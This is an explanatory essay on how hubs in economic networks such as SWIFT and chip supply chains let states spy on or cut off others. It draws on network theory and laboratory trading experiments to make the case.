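# Structural asymmetry in economic networks as a precondition for weaponising interdependence

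## What does it mean to weaponise interdependence?

Weaponised interdependence is a state's use of its authority over central points of an economic network to spy on others or cut them off. These networks carry money, data and goods across borders, and private firms built most of them for commercial reasons. The idea belongs to the study of economic statecraft, which looks at how governments use trade, finance and technology to influence other governments. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) named the idea and gave it its standard form in *Weaponized Interdependence*.

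Farrell and Newman's argument begins with structural asymmetry, meaning that most points in a network are easy to avoid but some are not. As global networks grow, exchange concentrates in a few intermediaries, and this pattern tends to last. A state with political authority over those intermediaries and suitable institutions at home can gather information about others, shut them out, press them to change policy or deter them from acting. Most states have no such authority. In 2019 they thought that only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China had this advantage, though others might play a disruptive role. Their 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The Weaponized World Economy*, described a United States that had to defend itself against other powers' points of control.

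The 2019 article also states the converse: "Where there are no network asymmetries, it will be difficult to weaponize interdependence."

### Nodes, ties and hubs

The vocabulary comes from network theory. A node is a firm, institution or country in a network, and a tie is a flow of goods, money or information between two nodes. A node's degree is its number of ties. A route is any chain of ties from one node to another.

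If five banks each keep a direct line to every other bank for sending payment instructions, they need ten lines. Each bank has four lines, or a degree of four, and if the line between two banks fails, they can pass the message through any of the other three. If the banks replace these lines with one line each to a clearing house, they need only five, which is a good commercial reason for the change. But the clearing house now has a degree of five, each bank has a degree of one, and every route between two banks runs through the clearing house. It has become a hub, a node through which an unusually large share of a network's flows passes.

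The difference matters when a government can command a bank or the clearing house. In the fully linked network, a government that commands one bank can close that bank's four lines, leaving each of the other banks with three partners. A government that commands the clearing house can cut any one bank off from the other four, which continue trading among themselves. It can also read the traffic between all ten pairs of banks, whereas a bank in the fully linked network ordinarily sees only the traffic of the four pairs it belongs to.

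A high degree does not produce this result by itself. If the five banks were also connected to a second clearing house outside the government's reach, the first would keep its degree of five but lose its hold, because a bank that lost access to one could use the other. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's bet on electric-vehicle batteries, makes a similar point, that a foreign controller of a conduit for something vital holds a chokepoint only if the country cannot get it through another. In *The New Network Literature*, a review of a later book that Farrell and Newman edited with Daniel Drezner, Stuster (2021) likewise explains that the network position that interests them is that of a broker between nodes that lack other connections.

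### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. The panopticon effect is the ability to learn about others from the information that passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a building designed so that one or a few people at the centre could watch everyone else. Firms already record transactions and messages for their own purposes, so the state can demand or tap those records instead of collecting everything itself. The chokepoint effect is the ability to coerce others by limiting or denying their use of a hub. This works because the hub is hard to bypass and so much more efficient than the alternatives that losing access is harmful. The United States has used both effects at SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international payments.

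Neither effect is new. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Harold James on the decades before the First World War, when Britain was the centre of world trade, finance and insurance. That position gave British planners an unusual view of where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them. Britain also had a near monopoly of the communications infrastructure that trade relied on, and the historian Nicholas Lambert has described its extensive plans to use that monopoly to disrupt its adversaries' economies. Heidi Tworek has shown that Germany responded to British control of the submarine telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless as an alternative.

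A government may be able to use one of the two effects without the other. It may have the laws and agencies it needs to read what passes through a hub, but no good way to order the hub to turn customers away.

### Three sources of economic power

Farrell and Newman distinguish weaponised interdependence, which relies on a country's position in a network, from economic pressure that relies on two older and better-studied sources of power: a large home market and another country's dependence.

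A state with a large home market can demand something in return for access to it, or raise tariffs if refused, because foreign firms want its customers. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, counts the size of the American market among the assets that gave Donald Trump leverage. This kind of leverage does not require the state to be a hub in a network. The threat concerns the state's own purchases, so an exporter that can find other buyers can avoid much of the harm.

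The classic account of dependence between two countries is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. In a June 2026 essay quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger credit Hirschman with rejecting the view that trade must be politically harmless because it is voluntary. Both sides can gain from trade, but if one gains more, the other has less to lose and can threaten to stop trading. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye refined the idea in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) by distinguishing sensitivity from vulnerability. A country's sensitivity is how much an outside shock harms it before its government changes policy, and its vulnerability is how much harm remains after the government has adjusted as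 well as it can. A country that buys all its gas from one neighbour and could switch suppliers within a month is sensitive but not very vulnerable.

In practice, market size and dependence overlap heavily. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates what each side of a trading relationship would lose if trade between them stopped. It finds that much of the inequality follows economic size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. By this measure, the United States would lose less than half as much as China from a complete break, yet theirs is one of the more balanced relationships in the world. The country imposing sanctions was the stronger side in 32 of 36 cases begun between 1998 and 2022. We would expect this pattern if ordinary sanctions relied mainly on size and dependence, but it cannot show how much control of a hub adds.

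A hub also lets the state that controls it influence exchanges in which it takes no part. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, some of which might have no presence in the United States at all. The penalties mattered to those firms largely because of the country's position in the global financial network. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the European Union had been able to close only their own markets, or to squeeze only those who depended on them directly, their adversaries could readily have found other financial partners. Hirschman had less reason to consider this because, as Eichengreen points out, international financial markets had fallen into disarray in the 1930s and were inactive when he was writing.

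### The view the article opposed

Keohane and Nye are also the main representatives of the liberal position that Farrell and Newman contest. Liberals in this sense hold that dense economic ties spread power among many actors and make each side vulnerable to the other, so that coercion is less worthwhile than it used to be. In their introduction to a 2000 Brookings volume on governance and globalisation, Keohane and Nye already described the world economy in terms of networks and accepted that the United States stood at the centre of many of them. They thought this position mainly gave Americans "soft power", the ability to get others to want what Americans want, and they regarded the processes behind it as reciprocal in many respects.

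In *US is Not the World's Hub*, Nye (2002) argued against picturing the world as an American hub with spokes. Europe and Japan offered significant alternative nodes in trade, and money for emerging markets flowed through London, Frankfurt and Tokyo as well as New York. The financial crises of 1997 and the attacks of September 2001 had shown that the hub and the spokes were vulnerable to each other. Nye also argued that the network was changing shape. A central player gains most from what network theorists call structural holes, gaps where other participants have no connection with each other. Nye expected the internet to fill these gaps with cheap alternative links, weakening the hub, and cited a projection that by 2003 there would be 60 million more internet users abroad than in the United States.

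Anne-Marie Slaughter, another liberal theorist, later offered a more hopeful picture. In *The Chessboard and the Web* (2017), she describes world politics as a web in which any number of paths may join two points. In her view, diplomacy then means finding the right connections for a task, and "power with" others counts for more than "power over" them.

Farrell and Newman reply that the important economic networks have moved the other way, towards hubs and spokes. Stuster thinks Farrell and Newman caricature most of the earlier literature, and the complaint is partly justified. Keohane's own definition of cooperation included discord, and Nye granted that the hub-and-spokes picture held "some truth". The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, and is mostly about the direction of change. Keohane and Nye expected asymmetries to shrink with time, while Farrell and Newman expect them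 to persist or grow. Nye's figure for internet users does not settle this, even if the projection was right, because it only compares the number of users abroad with the number in the United States. Users abroad weaken an American hub only if their traffic to one another bypasses it.

### What "precondition" means

Structural asymmetry is a necessary but not sufficient condition for weaponising a network. The state must also have legal or physical reach over the hub and institutions that can make use of it. Asymmetry is a precondition only for this form of coercion. A government can put tariffs on imports, stop selling a neighbour something it relies on, or blockade a port without a hub, so a successful tariff threat is not evidence against the claim that weaponising a network requires asymmetry.

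Farrell and Newman wrote that weaponising interdependence is "difficult" without asymmetry, which is a little weaker than calling asymmetry "necessary". They gave the oil market, with its many suppliers, as an example. Their softer word may be the better one. Stuster's review describes two arms programmes that Florian David Bodamer and Kaija Schilde studied as relatively symmetric networks: the F-35 fighter, from which the United States expelled Turkey, and the Eurofighter, whose sale to Saudi Arabia Germany led the way in blocking. Leading members could use even these networks to coerce, but doing so had drawbacks for them. Replacing the parts made in Turkey was likely to cost upward of $1.5 billion, and the German decision annoyed France and Britain. These cases fit quite well with the weaker claim that asymmetry reduces such drawbacks enough for states to coerce often, but they count against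 the claim that this kind of coercion is impossible without a hub.

The 2019 article provides only a limited test of the structural half of its thesis, because both of its case studies, financial messaging and the internet, concern networks with hubs. The cases differ in the institutions through which the United States could act, so comparing them provides good evidence that institutions matter and that market size alone does not explain the outcome. The article relies on the counterfactual about other financial partners and the brief remark about oil to show what happens without a hub.

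The ability to coerce also does not guarantee that the target gives way. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) observes that the framework explains why hub states have leverage but explains the target's response by its place in the network, leaving out its internal politics. Bruce Jentleson made a related objection in the volume that Stuster reviewed, arguing that measuring a state's power does not show whether its policies achieved what it wanted.

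### How an AI chip is made

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that the same reasoning extends to AI hardware. Following the argument requires a rough idea of how an AI chip is made. A design company such as Nvidia designs the processor using electronic design automation software, without which nobody could lay out and check a circuit of billions of transistors. The company then sends the design to a foundry, which manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by repeatedly depositing material, printing a pattern on it with light (lithography) and etching away what the pattern leaves exposed. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for their finest layers, while older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser layers and most simpler chips. Other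 manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. In advanced packaging, a foundry or a specialist firm joins the processor and the memory into one unit, which goes into a server. All of these stages use materials from further up the chain, including very pure silicon, light-sensitive chemicals, special gases, and metals such as gallium and the rare earths, some of which go into the manufacturing machines rather than the chip.

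## Why do economic networks develop hubs?

Farrell and Newman trace hubs to the separate decisions of many firms, each looking for a cheaper or more profitable way to do business. Several mechanisms can turn those decisions into a hub. A hub gives a state little leverage if outsiders can quickly replace it, so that leverage depends partly on which mechanism is at work and what a rival would need to overcome it.

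### Preferential attachment

The simplest model has no prices or plans in it. A network grows one node at a time, and each newcomer is more likely to attach itself to a node that already has many ties. As Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, recounts, Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert made this mechanism famous in 1999 under the name preferential attachment, though others had described it earlier. The probability *p* that a newcomer picks node *i* is that node's degree *k* divided by the sum of all degrees:

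*p*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ / (*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ)

Suppose bank B has ties to banks A and C, which have no other ties. B has two ties and A has one, so the first newcomer picks B with probability 2/4 and A with probability 1/4. If it picks B, B's chance of attracting the next newcomer stays at one half (3/6), but A's falls to 1/6. The table gives the average result over many repetitions when each newcomer brings one tie. The last two columns show the results if newcomers choose at random, ignoring existing ties.

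| Newcomers so far | B, preferential | A, preferential | B, blind choice | A, blind choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 47.6 | 23.8 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

B's lead of one tie grows to almost 24 under preferential attachment and stays at one under blind choice. The thousand newcomers end up with fewer than two ties each on average. Early luck has lasting effects, so a single run can turn out differently. If the first newcomer happens to pick A, A and B are level and either may pull ahead.

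Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, gives a formula for the long-run distribution of ties per node. When each newcomer brings one tie, the formula implies that two-thirds of nodes have a single tie, about one in 66 has more than ten, and about one in 5,000 has more than a hundred. Wang's version also adds a constant to every node's degree before the draw. A large positive constant makes the choice almost independent of degree and leaves fewer hubs, so the strength of the preference also matters.

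The model predicts that the oldest nodes become the hubs, but *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes an early dispute over data on websites, where the hubs were not necessarily the oldest sites. The model also gives no reason for a newcomer and a well-connected node to want a tie with each other, so we need economics to explain why they would.

### Why firms choose the same hub, and stay

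A service has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. A bank can reach ten partners through a messaging service with ten members and a thousand through one with a thousand, so it may prefer the larger service even if the smaller one is faster. Network effects alone do not require a single operator. National operators ran Telex, the teleprinter network that banks used before SWIFT, under coordinated technical standards. Telex had an estimated one million users or more by the late 1970s, according to *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009* (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012). A hub forms because the provider wants to save on lines, as with the five banks and their clearing house.

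With increasing returns to scale, the average cost of a product falls as its producer makes more of it. If a messaging system costs $10 million a year to run regardless of traffic, each message costs a dollar when there are 10 million of them and ten cents when there are 100 million. The larger provider can undercut the smaller one, even if customers do not care who else uses the service.

Learning by doing usually means that a firm gets better at a task by repeating it. Farrell and Newman use the term more broadly. In their account, a central node has more information and relationships than others, and other firms connect to it to keep learning too.

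Once most users have settled on a hub, the difficulty of coordinating a move protects it. A bank that switches to a better system alone loses its connection to the partners that stay behind. All the banks might therefore stay, even if each would prefer the rival system if the others moved too. Farrell and Newman give the example of Facebook, which has kept its users despite rivals that were ostensibly better or less intrusive. Economists call this lock-in. It deters a single dissatisfied customer from leaving much more than it deters a large group that can agree on a date to leave.

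These pressures affected even the internet, whose designers wanted many routes and no privileged node. Nye had expected it to fill the gaps between the spokes. But fibre-optic cables are far more efficient than satellites, and according to Farrell and Newman, about 300 of them carry 97 per cent of intercontinental traffic. That is far from a single hub, but when a ship's anchor cut two cables near Egypt in 2008, much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down.

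### The growth of SWIFT

Before SWIFT, a cross-border payment often took more than ten Telex messages, written in free text that a clerk had to interpret and retype. Large banks began to build private systems in response. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed one called MARTI and hoped other banks would adopt it. They balked, partly because they worried about depending on a competitor.

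A consortium of six large banks had already started an alternative, a message-switching project, in the late 1960s. By 1971 it had attracted 68 banks in 11 countries to sponsor two feasibility studies. In May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a non-profit cooperative. They put its headquarters in Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London.

SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when it had about 500 member firms in 22 countries. The network effect initially favoured Telex, which reached far more people. Scott and Zachariadis describe how SWIFT overcame this. A former Citigroup executive told them that about 60 per cent of the 20 largest international banks' dealings were with each other, so a small group could capture much of the benefit without waiting for the rest. The designers also kept the new format close to Telex. A bank could prepare a message once and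 its software would send it over whichever network the recipient used, so joining early did not cut the bank off from anyone.

SWIFT traffic passed 120,000 messages a day in February 1979. According to Swift's *Our story*, more than 2,800 institutions were sending nearly 300 million messages a year by the end of the 1980s. In 2016, according to Farrell and Newman, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries sent over 6.5 billion messages. Small banks had good reason to follow the founders. *The Long-Term Effect of Digital Innovation on Bank Performance* (Scott, Van Reenen and Zachariadis, 2017) tracked 6,848 banks in 29 countries and found that adopting SWIFT had large long-term effects on profitability, which were greater for small banks than for large ones. Some banks also began using SWIFT's message formats for their internal traffic, which presumably made leaving more expensive.

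In the 1990s the French post office, La Poste, asked to join SWIFT for its banking business, but SWIFT refused because La Poste was not a traditional bank. The European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopolistic position in international payment messaging and had to give open access. The ruling enlarged that monopoly, because more institutions then joined SWIFT and came to depend on it.

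Scott and Zachariadis write that SWIFT's founders wanted a closed society with common standards and were not thinking about network effects, or about the sanctions on Iran for which governments later used the system. The history fits network effects and lock-in well but preferential attachment rather poorly, since telex was the older and much larger network. Telex lost this business because a few hundred banks, including some of the largest, agreed to move together.

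### When is a hub stable?

A hub might still be temporary if its users would gain by forming ties that bypass it. *Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2007) examines this with a model in which traders add and drop ties as they choose. Every pair of traders with a route between them produces one unit of gain, and each tie costs each of its two parties *c*.

The crucial assumption concerns how traders share the gain. Two traders with a direct tie take half each. If they trade through others, they split the gain equally with every critical intermediary, meaning one that lies on all routes between them. An intermediary they could bypass earns nothing, because competing routes drive its fee to zero.

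If ten traders all have ties to one another and each pays 0.3 per tie, a trader earns 0.5 from each of its nine partners and keeps 1.8 after paying for its ties. But any trader can do better by dropping a tie. It can still reach that partner through any of the eight others, none of them critical, so it still earns the 0.5 and saves 0.3. The same is true in any fully connected network of four or more traders, so such a network is never stable under this rule.

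If nine of the traders instead have a single tie each, to the tenth, that trader becomes a hub. Each of the nine earns a half from dealing with the hub and a third from dealing with each of the other eight, or about 2.9 after costs. The hub earns 13.8, mostly from its third share in the 36 deals among the other nine. Two of the nine could bypass the hub with a direct tie, but each would gain only one-sixth, by raising its share of one deal from a third to a half, and the tie would cost each of them 0.3. Despite the inequality, the nine each earn more than the 1.8 they had when everyone was directly connected, so they have a commercial reason to accept their dependence on the hub.

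In an earlier draft of the article, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) show that with many traders, the only stable outcomes over a wide range of costs are a hub-and-spoke network and no network at all. A ring, in which every trader has two ties and earns the same, is unstable because two traders on opposite sides can connect with each other and each drop one old tie. This turns the ring into a line, with those two traders near the middle collecting fees.

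This result depends on its assumptions. Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2020), in *Brokerage*, consider a different rule, under which traders always use a shortest route and pay whoever is on it, even when another route is available. A trader that drops a tie then loses part of its gain, and the fully connected network is stable if ties are cheap enough. They also show that the ring remains stable under the original rule if two traders cannot add one tie and drop others in the same move.

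Choi and colleagues then tested the rules on 600 people, in groups of 50 who could make and break ties on a screen for six minutes a round. Under the original rule, which Goyal and Vega-Redondo had used to predict hubs, the groups instead built sparse networks with long loops, and earnings were nearly equal. Under the shortest-route rule, a hub appeared and earned more than 12 times the median.

Another limit in the 2007 article is that traders who can each manage only a few ties form a ring and receive equal payoffs. A hub has to be able to serve almost everyone, which an electronic switchboard can do cheaply. SWIFT also differs from the model's hub because its users own it, which may be why banks that had refused to depend on Citibank were willing to depend on SWIFT.

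### The dispute over power laws

Network scientists have argued for two decades about how unequal real networks are. In a network that follows a power law, the share of nodes with *k* ties (degree *k*) is proportional to *k* raised to the power −α. If α is 3, nodes with 20 ties are one-eighth as common as nodes with 10, and nodes with 200 are one-eighth as common as nodes with 100. Such networks are called scale-free because this ratio is the same at every size. Barabási and Albert reported the pattern in three networks and argued that it was universal.

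*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) tested for scale-free structure in 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. Only 4 per cent met the strictest standard for a scale-free network, and 49 per cent met none of the standards. A log-normal distribution, which can also be very unequal, fitted at least as well as a power law in 88 per cent of cases.

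A reply, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), argued that the limited size of many networks obscures an underlying scale-free form. The question is hard to settle partly because measurements differ by method. Wang reanalysed 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection with two fitting methods. In 10.6 per cent of them, the methods disagreed about whether the exponent implied finite or infinite variance, a distinction that matters in theory.

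Farrell and Newman say the exact classification is irrelevant to them as long as the networks are highly unequal. They are right about the choice between a power law and a log-normal, since a state can use a hub in either. Holme reports a similar view among network scientists, that a heavy tail matters far more than a perfect power law. But Broido and Clauset also compared the power law with an exponential distribution, which produces few extreme hubs. The exponential did better in 41 per cent of data sets and worse in 33 per cent. This is a bigger problem for the general claim that networks tend towards hubs, and a good reason to check each economic network separately. Even knowing a network's distribution would not show whether anyone can avoid its hubs.

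### Why production chains concentrate

*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* suggests that growth models of this kind may suit social or virtual networks better than systems with strong technological and economic constraints. Those constraints are very strong in manufacturing. A chipmaker does not buy a machine to communicate with other chipmakers that own one, so network effects explain little of the concentration among suppliers.

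Fixed costs explain more of why hubs develop. Suppose that developing a new machine costs $6 billion, building each one costs $100 million, and the whole world will buy 100 of them. A single supplier can cover its costs at $160 million a machine, but two suppliers that split the market equally would each need $220 million. A second supplier therefore has little reason to enter, and investors have little reason to back it.

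The small number of customers makes entry harder still. A messaging service can start with minor users and improve, but a new toolmaker may have only a handful of possible buyers, each with a production line worth billions that a faulty machine could stop. The toolmaker needs experience on a working line to make its machine reliable, so one of these buyers has to take that risk first. Much of what the established supplier has learned on such lines is tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. A rival cannot get it from drawings and patents, and gets only some of it by hiring a few of the engineers.

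A rival to SWIFT could have working software fairly soon and still fail because nobody joins, though a government that can order its banks to switch together removes much of that obstacle. A rival to a toolmaker such as the Dutch company ASML would need years to build a machine good enough to buy, but its first customer could then switch without waiting for anyone else.

Counting ties can also miss a production hub. A supplier with five customers has a degree of only five, lower than an ordinary bank's. If none of the five can make its product without that supplier, everyone who buys from them also depends on the supplier, usually without dealing with it.

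## Why does a hub allow coercion when an evenly connected network does not?

Three networks of six firms each show how much a government's leverage depends on whether other firms can bypass the one it controls. In a star, five firms are each tied only to the sixth, the hub. In a ring, each firm is tied to its two neighbours. In a complete network, every firm is tied to every other.

Network theorists use betweenness to measure how much a node lies on the shortest routes between other nodes. For each pair of other nodes, they take the share of shortest routes that run through the node, then add up the shares. The hub of the star lies on the only route between each of the ten pairs of outer firms, so its betweenness is 10. A firm in the ring scores 1 for the pair formed by its two neighbours. It also scores a half for each of two pairs that face each other across the ring, because each pair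 has two equally short routes and the firm lies on one of them, which brings its total to 2. In the complete network, every firm scores 0 because all firms deal with each other directly.

The table shows what happens to the other five firms if a government closes one.

| Network | Ties | Firm closed | Its betweenness | Pairs that can still trade | Pairs with a longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
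| Star | 5 | Hub | 10 | 0 of 10 | none left |
| Star | 5 | Outer firm | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Ring | 6 | Any | 2 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Complete | 15 | Any | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The star's hub is a critical node because it lies on every route between the other firms. The ring has no critical node, although every firm in it has some betweenness. Closing one firm turns the ring into a line of five, and only the closed firm's two neighbours are further apart as a result, with goods between them taking four steps instead of two.

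But closing one firm turns the ring into a line, and the middle firm of that line separates the two firms on its left from the two on its right. If the government closes that firm too, only two of the six pairs among the remaining firms can trade. The mathematician Karl Menger proved the general result in 1927. For two firms without a direct tie, the smallest number of intermediaries a government must close to separate them equals the largest number of routes between them that share no intermediary. That number is one in the star and two in the ring. A government that commands two well-placed firms, or two allied governments that command one each, could therefore use a ring much as a single government uses a star.

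### What a detour costs

When a node closes, the firms that used it lose either the extra cost of their next-best route or the value of the trade, whichever is smaller. Counting steps does not measure this loss. Suppose two firms would gain 100 between them from a trade, and passing through a certain node costs them nothing. If the node is on their only route, closing it costs them the whole 100. If they have another route that is just as good, they lose nothing. If the other route costs 30 more, they take it and lose 30. If it costs 130 more, which is more than the trade is worth, they give up the trade and lose 100.

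The most harm *h* that closing a node can do to a trade is therefore

*h* = min(*V*, *d*)

where *V* is the value of the trade and *d* is the extra cost of the best route round the node. At a critical node there is no such route, so *h* equals *V*. In the complete network *d* is zero for every pair.

The extra cost of the detour also limits what the node's owner can charge. If the detour costs 30 more, a fee above 30 drives the traffic away. The higher the fee firms already pay, the less harm the owner can threaten by closing the node, because closure would also end the fee. If they pay 20 to use the node, closing it forces them to spend 30 on the detour but saves them the 20, so they lose only 10.

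*V* is the value of the whole trade, which can be much larger than the price of whatever passes through the node. If a machine yields a gain of 100 and cannot work without a part that costs 2, losing the part costs 98. A small supplier deep in a production chain can do this kind of damage to companies many times its size.

The loss from being cut off also depends on how long it takes to set up a replacement. Suppose that the trade is worth 100 a year and that a replacement costing 30 a year more takes two years to set up. Over five years the firms lose 290 (two years at 100 and three at 30), against 150 if the replacement had been ready at once. The replacement's capacity matters too, and this tends to help the target, because an alternative too small to serve all of a hub's customers may be enough for the one customer that a government has shut out.

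### Critical nodes in the laboratory

The rule sets an upper limit, and it assumes that a route around a node gives people a cheaper choice. Whether intermediaries compete in this way is an empirical question. Before Syngjoo Choi and Sanjeev Goyal ran the experiment in which groups of 50 built their own networks, they and Andrea Galeotti studied this question in networks that participants could not change. *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal 2014; final version 2017) begins with a model of posted prices.

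A buyer and a seller want to trade across a network, and everyone else is a possible intermediary. All the intermediaries set their prices at the same time, and the buyer and seller choose the route with the lowest total price. Intermediaries on that route collect their prices, and the rest get nothing. If every route costs more than the trade is worth, there is no trade and nobody earns anything. The economists give the example of a tourist travelling from home in London to the Louvre. Taxis, buses and underground trains compete at both ends of the journey, but in their example only Eurostar runs between the two main stations, which makes it critical.

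The theory allows more than one outcome. Take a ring of six in which the buyer and seller face each other, so that each of the two routes has two intermediaries, and let the trade be worth 100. If all four intermediaries ask for nothing, none of them can gain by asking for more, because the trade would go the other way. Suppose instead that the two on one side ask for 50 each and the two on the other side ask for 100 each. Neither of the expensive pair can win the trade by lowering its own price, because the other's price already equals the full value of the trade. The cheaper pair then takes the full 100, although neither of them is critical. If all four ask for 100, the trade fails, and again no intermediary can change that alone. Intermediaries can therefore have power because their competitors fail to coordinate, even where the network's structure gives them none.

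A 2013 version of *Trading in Networks*, by Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, describes an experiment that put people into six networks. Four were rings of 4, 6, 8 and 10 people. The fifth was the ring of six with two extra traders attached to each member, and those traders could reach the rest of the network only through that member. The sixth was the same except that the six inner members also had direct ties to one another. The buyer and seller split equally whatever the intermediaries left.

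In the rings, every trade went ahead. After some early learning, the intermediaries together usually took between 5 and 20 per cent of its value. Those on the longer route charged less than those on the shorter one, and about a third of trades took the longer route. In the two networks with extra traders, about 95 per cent of trades went ahead. The intermediaries took between 80 and 100 per cent of the value when a trade had to pass through a critical intermediary, but about as little as in the rings when it did not. When critical and non-critical intermediaries shared a route, the critical ones charged more, and Choi and colleagues concluded that they received most of the gain.

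In the sixth network, the six inner members are all linked to one another, so none has an advantage over the others. But each also has two outsiders who depend on it entirely. To decide whether a network is connected evenly enough to prevent coercion, we therefore have to include everyone a government might want to coerce, not only the well-connected members at the centre.

Two critical intermediaries on the same route must share the gain from trade, so neither can normally collect all of it. In the experiments, they charged similar prices. Yet either can stop the whole trade by refusing to handle it. The profits of a firm that owns a critical node may therefore be a poor guide to the damage its government could do by using that node.

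### High tolls without a critical node

*Effect of network topology and node centrality on trading* (Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment that complicates this result. People played the same pricing game in networks of 26 nodes, with three ties per node on average and no critical node. One network had random ties, and the other was a small-world network, in which most ties connect near neighbours and a few are long shortcuts. Participants named prices between 0 and 100 for fifteen rounds, then moved to new positions. After each round, they saw which route had won and what everyone had charged.

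The cheapest route cost an average of 28 in the random network and 77 in the small-world network, though it should have cost close to nothing if only critical nodes could collect large fees. In the small-world network, nearly a third of trades failed because every route cost more than 100. *Trading in Complex Networks*, an earlier account by Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2019), also covers a random network of 50 nodes with an average of four ties each, where the cheapest route cost only about 6. The three networks together involved 144 people.

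The participants seem to have followed a simple habit. Those on the winning route raised their price by an average of 2.6 in the next round, and those off it cut theirs by 1.2. Suppose that several equally long routes, with no intermediaries in common, take turns winning. With three routes, each person makes one rise of 2.6 for every two cuts of 1.2, so prices creep up by 0.2 every three rounds. With four routes, three cuts outweigh the rise and prices fall. Similarly, when Cardoso and colleagues simulated this habit for 10,000 rounds, the cost of trading fell to zero once there were more than three separate routes. A single spare route means that no node is critical, but it may not be enough to keep prices low.

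There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. Choi and colleagues cite research by Dan Li and Norman Schürhoff on the American municipal bond market, where 20 to 30 of roughly 700 dealers form a core. These central dealers charge significantly larger margins than the others, although there are so many of them that it is unlikely that most are critical.

These results weaken the claim that intermediaries earn large fees only at critical nodes, but they weaken the claim about coercion less. Costs were high in the larger experiment because five or six people on a route each added a fee, and none of them could control the trade alone. A participant's price was unrelated to the share of possible routes that ran through them. Earnings did rise with the share of the *shortest* routes, because people on those were more often on the winning one. If a government had taken control of one of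 these intermediaries and closed it, the trade could have moved to the next-cheapest route, and the loss would have been the difference in cost between the two routes.

The experiments gave no player a reason to refuse service. They bear on coercion only because a detour around a node limits both what the node can charge and how much harm closing it can do. Researchers could test coercion directly by paying one player to shut out another and measuring what the excluded player loses.

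### Why the number of ties is a poor guide

Farrell and Newman describe hubs as nodes with far more connections than others, and they also refer to highly connected central intermediaries on which most other nodes depend. Nodes with many connections are often the ones others depend on, but a node can have either property without the other.

The five banks with a second clearing house, for example, no longer depended on the first, though its degree stayed the same. If rival governments control the two clearing houses, neither government can isolate a bank without the other's help. This matters once rivals start to build their own hubs. If two allies control the clearing houses, they in effect hold a single critical node for as long as they cooperate. Farrell and Newman similarly expect that, in financial messaging, the United States and its allies will be able to watch and cut off others "so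 long as they agree".

Now suppose two groups of ten firms, where each firm has direct ties to the other nine in its group. One shipping company connects the groups through one firm in each. The shipping company has two ties, fewer than anyone else in the network, but closing it ends trade between all 100 pairs of firms from different groups.

Sociologists reached the same conclusion about degree through experiments. Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi published one in 1983 whose design became standard in the field, according to a review by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), *Social Exchange Networks*. Two connected people bargain over how to divide a fixed number of points, making offers and counter-offers until they agree or run out of time, in which case both get nothing. Each person can complete a deal with only one partner per round. Cook and her colleagues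 also restricted what participants knew, so that a wish for fair shares would not even out the results.

A line of five people, A to E, shows the effect of this rule. C, in the middle, is weak, even though it has the highest betweenness (4, compared with 3 for B and D) and the same degree as B and D (two ties each). A can deal only with B, so it will accept a small share to avoid getting nothing. To deal with B, C has to match A's offer, and to deal with D, it has to match E's. Only two deals are possible in each round, so one person misses out, and it need never be B or D. In the 1983 experiment, which used a five-person network with this kind of pattern, the two people beside the centre did better than the person at the centre.

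Cook and Emerson had run another test in 1978 in which everyone had the same number of partners. When all deals were worth the same, differences in earnings shrank until they were very small. When deals with one person were worth more, that person kept an advantage. The number of partners was the same in both versions, so it could not explain why the results differed.

Cook and Yamagishi later built these findings into a theory, very close to the detour rule, in which the most that someone can get from a partner depends on that partner's best alternative. But the people in these experiments bargain over their own deals and do not carry anyone else's goods, and the limit of one deal per round explains much of the result. That limit makes the setting more like a factory at full capacity than a messaging system that can always take another customer. Still, the experiments count against any version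 of the thesis in which a large number of ties is itself the source of power. Farrell and Newman's argument does not need that version, because their account of the chokepoint effect relies on how hard a hub is to circumvent.

### When a cut-off hurts both sides

Symmetry can also refer to losses, and the liberal writers whom Farrell and Newman criticise often meant this when they called dependence reciprocal. Joseph Nye, for instance, has argued that "entanglement" between economies and information systems discourages cyberattacks, because a state that attacks another may damage itself.

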